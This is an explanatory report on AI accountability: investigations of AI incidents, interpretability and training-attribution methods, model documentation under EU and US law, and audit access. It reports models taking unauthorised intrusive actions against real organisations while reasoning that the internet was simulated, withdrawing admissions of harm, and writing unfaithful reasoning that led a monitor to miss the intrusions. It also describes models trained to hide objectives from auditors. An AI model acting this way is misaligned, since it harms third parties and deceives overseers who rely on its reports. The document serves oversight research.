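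An internal research model broke off its attack after noticing a real company's name, but this apparently better behavior was rare. When the investigators replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Anthropic does not know whether it would have stopped later in the others. A transcript records only one of the many things a model might have done. When the investigators told the same model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every run, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

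The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident had tried to give up. Its command to end the task failed because of an error in Anthropic's testing software, and it tried seven more times before the session ended. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth than the others and considers it less worrying. Much of the explanation is that people had built an exercise with no working way to quit.

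These experiments explain much more than the transcripts alone because they identify changes that would have altered the outcome. A developer can act on those changes without deciding what the model believed. But edited transcripts are not quite the situations the models faced, and a rerun that starts halfway through includes whatever the model had already done. AI graders classified most of the outputs, and staff could not check them all. Anthropic is therefore more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

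### What the investigation left open

Anthropic could not establish whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed that the internet was a simulation. Some results suggest that it did not, or did not consistently. It admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, and in 27% when it was promised that no operator would read the reply. When it admitted possible harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. Its answers contradicted one another, so they cannot all have been honest reports of one belief. Yet the investigators found no sign that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. They sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

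Whether the model was sincere may matter less to a forum judging the company than what its staff knew and should have checked. It matters more for prevention, because a model that misreads evidence needs different training from one that recognises the danger but writes something else.

The faulty connection doesn't explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took a series of unauthorised actions.

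Readers have some reason for caution because Anthropic was investigating itself, though its account includes findings that embarrass the company. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. These steps may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. The same network generates them, and it does a great deal of computation for each word, most of which never appears in the text. Training usually rewards a correct final result, which a model can reach while describing its method wrongly. The model has also learned from many human explanations, so it can write a plausible one even if it is false.

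In 2025, Anthropic's researchers examined how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. They found that one path inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model got the right answer, but when asked how, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do. This explanation was unfaithful, meaning that it did not describe how the model had produced the answer.

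Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning would say so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks whose scoring had a loophole. It learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in most of the tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

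The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work about AI, takes the 25% to 39% range to mean that models can hide their true reasoning. "Hide" suggests intent, which the experiment did not test for. The written reasoning left out something that had affected the answer, which is a problem for an investigator whatever the reason.

A model can also easily use a hint without writing anything down. On a task too hard to solve that way, it has to write out more of its reasoning, which gives readers more evidence of how it reached its answer. But this protection is weakening. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that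 of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the September assessment, Anthropic tested whether an automated monitor, a Claude model that reads transcripts, would have caught the intrusions. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When investigators showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect for the internal research model. The monitor caught that incident only because the model's written reasoning described the harm, and it flagged nothing when shown the actions alone.

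A developer can't simply discard a model's written reasoning. Anthropic still trusts it and the model's answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That preference is reasonable, but the company's July account went wrong by relying on this evidence. Written reasoning seems safer as a source of hypotheses that developers can test with reruns.

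### Tracing an output through the model

Interpretability research offers a way to check a model's account against its computations. For every word, a language model calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model stores many concepts as overlapping patterns. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method for separating these patterns, called circuit tracing. In simplified form, it works like this:

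1. Researchers train a substitute for part of each layer. The substitute has to reproduce the layer's results using a very large set of units called features, only a few of which may be active at a time. This makes it more likely that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise.
2. They look at the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly, and label it accordingly, for example as "Texas".
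3. For one particular prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph.
4. They remove the weaker connections and group similar features, so that a person can read the graph.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or replace a feature, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

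When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas becoming active as an intermediate step towards the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model's answer changed to Sacramento. Being able to make this replacement gives the method an advantage over LIME, which doesn't use the original model's internal workings. Willison (2025), a software developer who summarised the papers on his blog, highlighted another finding, that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

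Such examples are the successes, and the researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a small test model, the best substitute chose the same next word as the original for only about half of a varied set of prompts, and the graphs fill the remaining gaps with error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also leaves out how the model decides which earlier words to attend to. A person needed hours to make sense of the graph even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the Mythos 5 transcript contains nearly 1,900 actions.

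For the 2026 incidents, the investigators used quicker tools that identify concepts without tracing a full path. One, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph of plain English. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 of its actions, and the paragraphs for 44 of these indicated that something was real. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. With it, the investigators found words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", slightly more often where the model called its surroundings simulated than in comparable passages (11.6% of positions against 8.2%).

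Anthropic treats these readings as weak evidence. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions. It described 4% of the model's reassuring answers in terms such as "building a justification for continuing", but that description would also fit a model sincerely arguing for continuing. A comparison with the internal research model is a little more persuasive, though the number of positive cases is small. The investigators found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which that model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on. They found no reliable sign of it in the answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

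The tools are improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a change to the Jacobian lens, which identifies concepts in a model's middle layers by averaging, over many pieces of text, how small changes there would affect what comes later. Some positions in the text add mostly noise to that average. The new version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate reading to each, and in effect discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results a colleague might share at a lab meeting, so it is still some way short of evidence that an inquiry could base a finding on.

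The laboratories have become less ambitious about complete explanations. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's team published in December 2025, describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The advantage that AI might have over human experts, whose brains nobody can inspect in this way, is therefore still small. At present, it would be unreasonable to blame a developer for failing to fully explain a model's inner workings, because nobody can.

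### Tracing a behaviour to its training

Developers can also ask where in training a behaviour came from. Large models are first pretrained on a huge body of text, then go through later stages that adapt them to particular tasks or teach them how to behave. If a fault came from one stage, the developer could change that stage.

Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. Milder forms appeared in about 2% to 3% of its training episodes and did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding them. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. They were in fact simulated, and the company suspects that so much practice in simulations may have biased its models towards assuming they are in one.

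A more informative test was to retrain the model. The researchers started from a copy of Mythos 5 saved halfway through a late stage of training and added a wider range of exercises to teach appropriate boundaries, such as impossible tasks where only accepting failure was rewarded. They scored the severity of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The halfway copy averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the retrained version 2.8. This is good evidence that the extra exercises would have helped, although it doesn't show what originally caused the fault.

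Retraining a large model for every such question would be very expensive. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, which they revised in 2026, propose a way to estimate the answer without retraining. They ask how the finished model would have behaved if one stage had never happened, and define the effect of stage S as

effect of S = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

Here x is an input, θ is the finished model's parameters, and γ measures performance, such as the log probability the model gives the right answer. A positive effect means the stage helped. The second term is unknown because that model does not exist.

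The method estimates how a training stage affected performance, using a record of the training run. Training consists of many small updates to the parameters, and the record contains the exact change, w, that each update t made. Later updates would have enlarged, shrunk or redirected that change, so the method multiplies w by a matrix for each later update in turn. The result, E, is the estimated difference that update t made to the final parameters. Multiplying E by the gradient of γ, which describes how performance responds to small changes in the parameters, gives the effect of that one update. The effect of the whole stage is the sum over its updates. Since E does not depend on x, a developer can calculate it once and reuse it for any number of questions.

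In one small demonstration, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on about a hundred images of handwritten digits, none of them 4s. At the thirtieth update they inserted a single 4. The method correctly identified that update as the one that most helped the network recognise 4s, including 4s it had never seen. The update also made the network slightly worse at recognising 9s, which look similar, and made almost no difference to 2s.

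They also checked the method's estimates by retraining the model without a given stage. On the digits, the estimates and the true effects had an average correlation of about 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On photographs of faces, the correlations were lower, from 0.55 to 0.84 depending on the stage. On chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, with one stage of training for each country, they ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. The triage tool's supplier might want a similar method to find out whether training on one hospital's records had made the tool worse at recognising heart attacks in women.

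The method is least reliable for early stages of training. It assumes that small changes have linear effects, and its possible error grows exponentially with the number of updates that follow. This makes questions about pretraining, the earliest and usually the longest stage, the hardest to answer, and some of them are among the most important. The developer must also have logged the whole run in detail. The mathematics covers a fairly simple training procedure, but developers of large language models generally use more complicated ones. Zhang and colleagues measured running times on language models of up to 410 million parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, and they call the method's use on large models an open question. The method also works less well if someone has scattered bad data evenly through the training, as a saboteur might.

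Despite the paper's title, the scores do not measure blame. Pretraining contributes to nearly every harm a language model does, because the model could do almost nothing without it, but this does not make the pretraining team guilty. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the scores as definitive evidence of individual fault, since a stage may reflect many earlier choices about data, labelling and equipment. Investigators can use a high score to decide which stage to examine, but they need the record of human decisions to find out who chose the data for that stage and what they knew.

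### Choices and test results

Many of the questions a forum would want to ask Anthropic about the intrusions do not concern the inside of a neural network. The company knew that it was running the models without their usual safeguards. Its staff could read the instructions, which did not say which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended, and nobody needs a theory of how models think to check whether a test machine can reach the internet. An outside partner built the exercises and may share responsibility for the faulty connection. Whether anyone owes the affected organisations compensation is a legal question.

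The company also had some warning. Its system cards, the reports it publishes on each model's abilities and risks, had already described milder versions of both faults. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer for users' passwords and other credentials. But Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how serious the problem was. The company had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. A forum could reasonably ask whether the company should have tried one, given what it had already seen.

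Anthropic has disclosed that it chose between two versions of Mythos 5, one trained on early forms of the exercises about boundaries and one not. The version without the exercises behaved slightly worse in tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version without them. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour, and no longer thinks they caused much of the laziness.

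Whether the choice was blameworthy depends on what the company knew at the time. The measured difference was small, and the company did not know that the exercises would work, but it knew it was giving up some training in good conduct for a more convenient product, and that the model would be capable of serious harm. A forum can weigh this using the test results and the reasons people gave at the time.

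After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise and measured how often its models did something severely harmful in them. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also did harm only when their reasoning correctly described the setting as fake. Still, Anthropic has now measured the tendency in both newer models, so it could hardly call a similar intrusion by either one unforeseeable.

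## What model documentation passes on to others

Most people who have to answer for an AI system did not build it. A hospital that buys a triage tool can't rerun its training or search the supplier's logs, as Anthropic could with its own models, so it depends on what the supplier writes down and hands over. If the supplier knows that the tool often misses heart attacks in patients without chest pain but leaves this out of the documentation, the hospital's managers may have a good excuse for those missed cases, and the supplier has more to explain.

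### From datasheets to system cards

In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. A year later Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document about a trained model. Large AI companies now publish system cards, which can be hundreds of pages long.

| Document | What its writers record |
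|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why they collected the data, what it contains, how they gathered and labelled it, and which uses it suits |
| Model card | The model's intended uses, how they tested it, and its accuracy for different groups of people |
| System card | The system's abilities, the dangers they tested for, the safeguards around the model, and misbehaviour they observed |

Companies use the names "model card" and "system card" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that model cards often discuss the wider system and system cards often discuss the model alone. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness in AI that generates text or images, argues that the older formats neglect the test procedure and proposes a card with enough detail for an independent group to repeat the test. This would help the hospital, because a supplier's accuracy figure is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know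 which patients were in the test.

### Separate documents under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires different documents for different readers. Its strictest documentation rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Article 11, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the developer to write a technical file before selling such a system and to keep it up to date. The file is for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that assess whether products meet the rules. Article 11 does not give a hospital using a triage system the right to see the file.

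The file must cover many human decisions. Annex IV requires the developer to explain its main design choices, its reasons for them, and its assumptions about the people customers will use the system on. The developer must also describe where the training data came from and how it selected and labelled the data. The people responsible for the tests must sign and date the reports. An authority investigating the woman's heart attack could therefore learn who approved the tests and what the developer had assumed about patients without chest pain.

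The hospital receives instructions for use. Article 13 requires these to state the system's purpose, the accuracy the hospital can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The supplier must also give the tool's performance for specific groups of patients "when appropriate", which leaves it some room to omit an unfavorable figure. The supplier doesn't have to make the tool explain each rating, but if the tool can provide information that helps explain its output, the instructions must describe that ability. Articles 14 and 26 add duties of human oversight.

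Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models on which other companies build products. Article 53 requires their developers to prepare three things:

- A technical file on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, which the developer must give to authorities on request. Annex XI lists the contents.
- Documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, but the developer may protect its trade secrets. The minimum contents, in Annex XII, include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical formats. They do not include evaluation results.
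- A public summary of the content used for training.

Developers who release a model's parameters and other details under an open-source licence don't have to prepare the file or the documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply, combines both in a single form. The form shows whether each item is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model.

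The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the AI Office from 2 August 2026 |
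| Technical files and instructions for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and triage | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on sale when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. So in December 2026, a company that supplies a new language model must already give documentation to a triage company that builds on it, but the triage company does not yet have to give the hospital anything under Article 13. It may have to give the hospital instructions under Europe's older medical device law.

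### American laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and all of them must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

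Some of this information goes only to officials. A provision of SB 53 quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) requires developers to summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and send the summary to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

Neither law would help the woman in the emergency department much. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. A triage tool that harms patients one at a time does not meet that definition, however many it harms in total.

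### How complete the documents are

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers companies that build large general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that went into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers gathered information on the other six. Companies could respond before the scores became final.

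The companies' transparency scores averaged about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They published many test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a buyer cannot tell whether a high score is partly due to training on those questions.

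The average had been 58 in 2024. Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a decline in transparency, but they also revised the indicators and added companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

Other surveys give quite different grades. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used language models to score the public documents for 50 AI models, and gave xAI about 80%, close to Microsoft and Anthropic. The Index gave xAI 14 out of 100, and the gap has a lot to do with what each scheme counts. The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, while about a third of the Index's indicators concern the resources used to build a model. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public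 sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the AI Act's documentation rules. The mean was 26.9 out of 42. The Swiss model Apertus 70B, which its developers designed with the Act in mind, scored highest, at 38.

Documents can be hard to compare even when they are complete. In the documentation for five leading models and 100 others, the Atlas found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. Most developers also avoid some topics. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined 26 model cards for code-writing models and found that they largely neglected social and labour questions about how developers had sourced the models.

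A legal duty has led companies to disclose more, but what they disclose is not very informative. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, looked for the public training summaries that Article 53 requires and graded those it found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The official template asks for the web domains a company has crawled, but no company named specific websites. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, so it is unclear whether it did. The grades reflect the group's own reading of the Act, and a regulator might be more lenient.

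System cards are much more detailed, but their length creates difficulties. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's card for the two models with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because these relied on internal tools or very large computing budgets. It also found unfavorable results under reassuring headlines. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result, but a reader who relied on the headline could miss it. Simula found similar problems in the other companies' cards and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors in some respects.

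Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold test results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they vary in how much detail they publish about tests of whether models could help make chemical or biological weapons, and sometimes withhold the results entirely because the findings are sensitive. That reason would not justify the supplier of a triage tool hiding how often the tool misses heart attacks.

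Many products also have no card of their own. An AI agent combines a model with tools, memory and instructions to carry out tasks, and its behaviour depends on all of these. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents. Only four have an agent-specific system card, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. For the rest, a customer may find test results for the underlying model and have to guess how far they apply to the product.

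None of these scores measures how good the tests were. A supplier could fill in every field of a form about a badly designed test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes its own scoring scheme for test reports, warns that developers could present a high completeness score as evidence of careful testing.

### How a known weakness gets lost

There may be several other companies between the one that trains a model and the person who uses it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how businesses assemble AI products from services that other businesses control. Some exam-monitoring software sold to universities, for example, repackages Amazon's face recognition service. If a face recognition service works poorly for some groups of people, so does every product built on it, and a university might not find out until something goes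 visibly wrong.

The "accountability horizon" is the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see who else is involved. It's often only one or two steps away. A model's developer doesn't know all the ways customers use it, and the customers don't know how the developer trained and tested it.

Suppose a new version of the triage tool uses another company's language model to read the nurses' notes, and the model's developer has found in testing that it often overlooks symptoms written in shorthand. The developer's system card gives the model's average score on medical questions but leaves out this result, which is one of thousands. The developer has no particular reason to mention it because it doesn't know that anyone is using the model for triage. The triage company never hears of the problem, and its tool does well in its own tests because they use old records that clerks had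 typed out in full. Its instructions to the hospital therefore don't warn about shorthand. When a nurse types "58F, N, jaw ache", the tool rates the case as low urgency.

Even if the triage company had discovered the weakness, the warning might not have reached the nurse. The company might have put it on page 60 of the instructions, and the hospital's buyer might have read that page and thought it too technical for the staff training. The hospital would then officially have known about the danger, but the nurse would have seen only a rating on a screen.

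*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why users may not learn of a risk. A company may keep a risk confidential for commercial reasons, or may not realise that it has created one. A risk can also come from how different companies' components interact, and so appear only once somebody uses the finished system. The triage example is partly of this kind, since a weakness with shorthand is harmless until someone gives the model to people who write in shorthand. The paper argues that responsibility should depend on what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By that standard, the triage company seems most at fault in the first version of the story. It knew less about the model than the developer did, but it knew that nurses would type the notes, and it could easily have tested the tool on real ones.

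Contracts and updates make the problem worse. Cobbe, Veale and Singh observe that large providers usually offer standard terms, disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services and reserve the right to change them, so a hospital that tested the tool in March may be using a different model by June. They also criticised an early draft of the AI Act for making customers answer for training and testing that only the model's developer controlled. The final Act partly meets this objection, because Article 53 requires the developer to inform the companies that build on its model. But the developer's duty extends only to those companies, and the triage company must then pass the information on.

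Cobbe, Veale and Singh conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both how a system was made and how it is used to assess its risks reliably. This is too pessimistic for a case like the triage tool. A hospital can measure how the complete tool performs on its own nurses' notes without knowing anything about the model inside, though a small clinic may lack the staff to do it. They also suggest requiring AI providers to ask customers about their purposes, as banks do. This would help, because a developer that knew it was supplying a triage company could send it the result about shorthand. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that researchers still know little about which organisations depend on which.

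### Recording decisions as well as models

Even perfect documents from the supplier would leave out what the hospital did. In a 2021 paper on automated decisions, Cobbe and colleagues propose a broader standard called reviewability. An organisation meets it by keeping records at every stage, from the decision to acquire a system to any later investigation, so that an outsider can review the whole process.

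The idea comes from English administrative law. When a citizen challenges an official's decision, a court generally asks whether the official reached it properly, for example by considering all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, rather than whether it was right. The official has no general duty to give reasons. A court could apply the same test to an automated decision by checking which factors the designers selected and what data the staff entered, and for the most part it wouldn't need anyone to explain the model.

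| Stage | Steps | Records in the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why the hospital wanted the tool, which risks it considered, and what it asked the supplier |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Who chose the patient records, and whether anyone tested the tool on nurses' notes |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Which version was running, what the nurse typed, what she saw, and how long the woman waited |
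| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What reviewers checked, what they found, and whom they told |

Model cards are less likely to contain records of commissioning decisions than any other records, because the customer makes those decisions. These records matter when people later disagree about what a system was for, as they do about what Maven, an American military AI system, was meant to check.

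For reviewability, Cobbe and colleagues want records that are relevant to the people who will review them, accurate, comprehensible, and no more detailed than necessary. Recording too much threatens privacy, but gaps in the records can lead reviewers to blame the wrong people. If the hospital logs everything its nurses type but keeps no minutes of the meeting at which managers shortened the training, an inquiry will find far more evidence about the nurse than about the managers.

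### Whether records can be trusted

One objection to reviewability is that people can write their records to satisfy a reviewer. A manager can write "we considered the risks to all patient groups" after a meeting where nobody mentioned them.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence of such behaviour from a survey of 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Twenty-three said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed large amounts of information to fit their performance targets and changed it back after the audit, so an auditor who looked only at the records as they stood that day would have found them in order.

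But 58 survey respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive. Some said that staff had become more careful. The survey's figures are a poor guide to how often people falsify records, though. The researchers recruited participants through an online platform, and most had no more than five years' experience. Participants were also reporting on their own workplaces, and managers may not notice evasion or may prefer not to mention it.

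Chappidi and colleagues also distinguish records *about* a system, such as risk assessments and training manuals, from records that come *from* it, such as automatic logs of what users typed and what the system returned. The objection applies mainly to records about a system, because people write them. Logs are harder to rewrite convincingly, particularly if a separate organisation holds a copy, though somebody still decides what the software logs. Logs also reveal little about motives. The triage tool's log could show that the nurse saw a low rating, but not why a manager thought twenty minutes of training was enough.

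An investigator can check the test reports in a supplier's file against the test logs. If the file contains a signed report of a test on handwritten or abbreviated notes, for example, the test should have left logs with dates and a version number. If those logs are missing, the report is weak evidence that the test took place, but the signature still identifies someone to question.

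## What auditors need to see and test

Most hospitals lack the staff to check a supplier's test reports against its logs, and the supplier may refuse to show its logs to a customer. An auditor can do this for them, and for the patients, insurers and regulators who will never see the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that published documents cannot replace this work, because many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and because outsiders have good reason to doubt companies that assess themselves.

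The auditor is a forum when it questions the supplier, and an actor when it justifies its report to the people who rely on it. To justify the report, it needs evidence that fits each of the supplier's claims. If the supplier claims to have tested the triage tool on 5,000 patients, the auditor can confirm this from the logs and with the staff who ran the tests. If the supplier claims that the tool misses fewer than one heart attack in fifty, the auditor has to test the tool or repeat the supplier's tests. Tests can more easily disprove than confirm a claim about the tool's inner workings, such as the claim that it doesn't use patients' ethnicity.

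### What each level of access can support

Unless a law requires otherwise, the company decides how much an auditor sees. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, observed that outside audits of leading models had mostly relied on sending the models questions and reading their answers. They argued that this was not enough and distinguished four kinds of access.

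| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could help to establish about the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | That the tool fails on a particular kind of case, or how often it failed in a set of tests |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | How close the tool came to giving a different rating |
| White-box | The model's parameters and internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Whether the model internally represents a patient's ethnicity, and how it behaves under the most effective attacks |
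| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Whether the supplier trained the tool on too few women, and what it did when a test went badly |

With black-box access, an auditor can prove that a failure exists by producing it. Proving that none exists is much harder, because nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything without further assumptions. Black-box access also hides how a system is put together. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. This matters because a customer might later switch the filter off.

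White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. The auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad output, while a black-box auditor has to guess. White-box access also lets the auditor train the model a little further to check for hidden harmful knowledge. Developers often train models to withhold such knowledge, but a small number of new examples can undo that training.

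Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to look for pandering in its conversations. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor could also try to train a second program to detect from that activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no program could detect this, the chatbot would probably not be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. That is stronger evidence than a set of conversations that show no pandering, though the auditor's program might fail because it was badly made.

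Outside-the-box access is often the most useful kind for assigning blame. An auditor with the supplier's internal results could discover that staff knew the tool had trouble with shorthand and released it anyway. The auditor couldn't learn that by querying the model or inspecting its parameters. Interviews also matter, because a written procedure doesn't show whether anyone followed it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Queries produce concrete evidence about the system, whatever type of model it contains, and auditors can repeat them cheaply. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the company gives the auditor the same version that customers use and the system behaves the same way for both.

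Companies object that deeper access could leak their trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run their analyses through a restricted connection without copying the parameters, or work at the company's offices under confidentiality agreements. Other industries manage comparable risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, sends inspectors into nuclear facilities.

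### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a fault in the model's aims. They trained a model on invented documents describing errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors and to conceal this. The model began to exploit the other errors too, although it had never been rewarded for doing so.

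Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its parameters and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send queries and did not find it. The result fits the argument for deeper access, but one unsuccessful team is little evidence, since its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. And because the successful teams all had both the parameters and the data, the result does not show how much each helped.

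People cannot play the game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built many more target models. They gave each copy of a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained it not to confess. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of discouraging confession, which produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

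With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%, and none used the model's internals. One made the target continue a piece of raw text, another made it write the user's next message, and a third supplied the opening words of its answer. In each case an assisting model wrote many varied prompts. One target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and the agent rarely discovered this by chatting. When the agent used the second tool, the target wrote messages from invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs.

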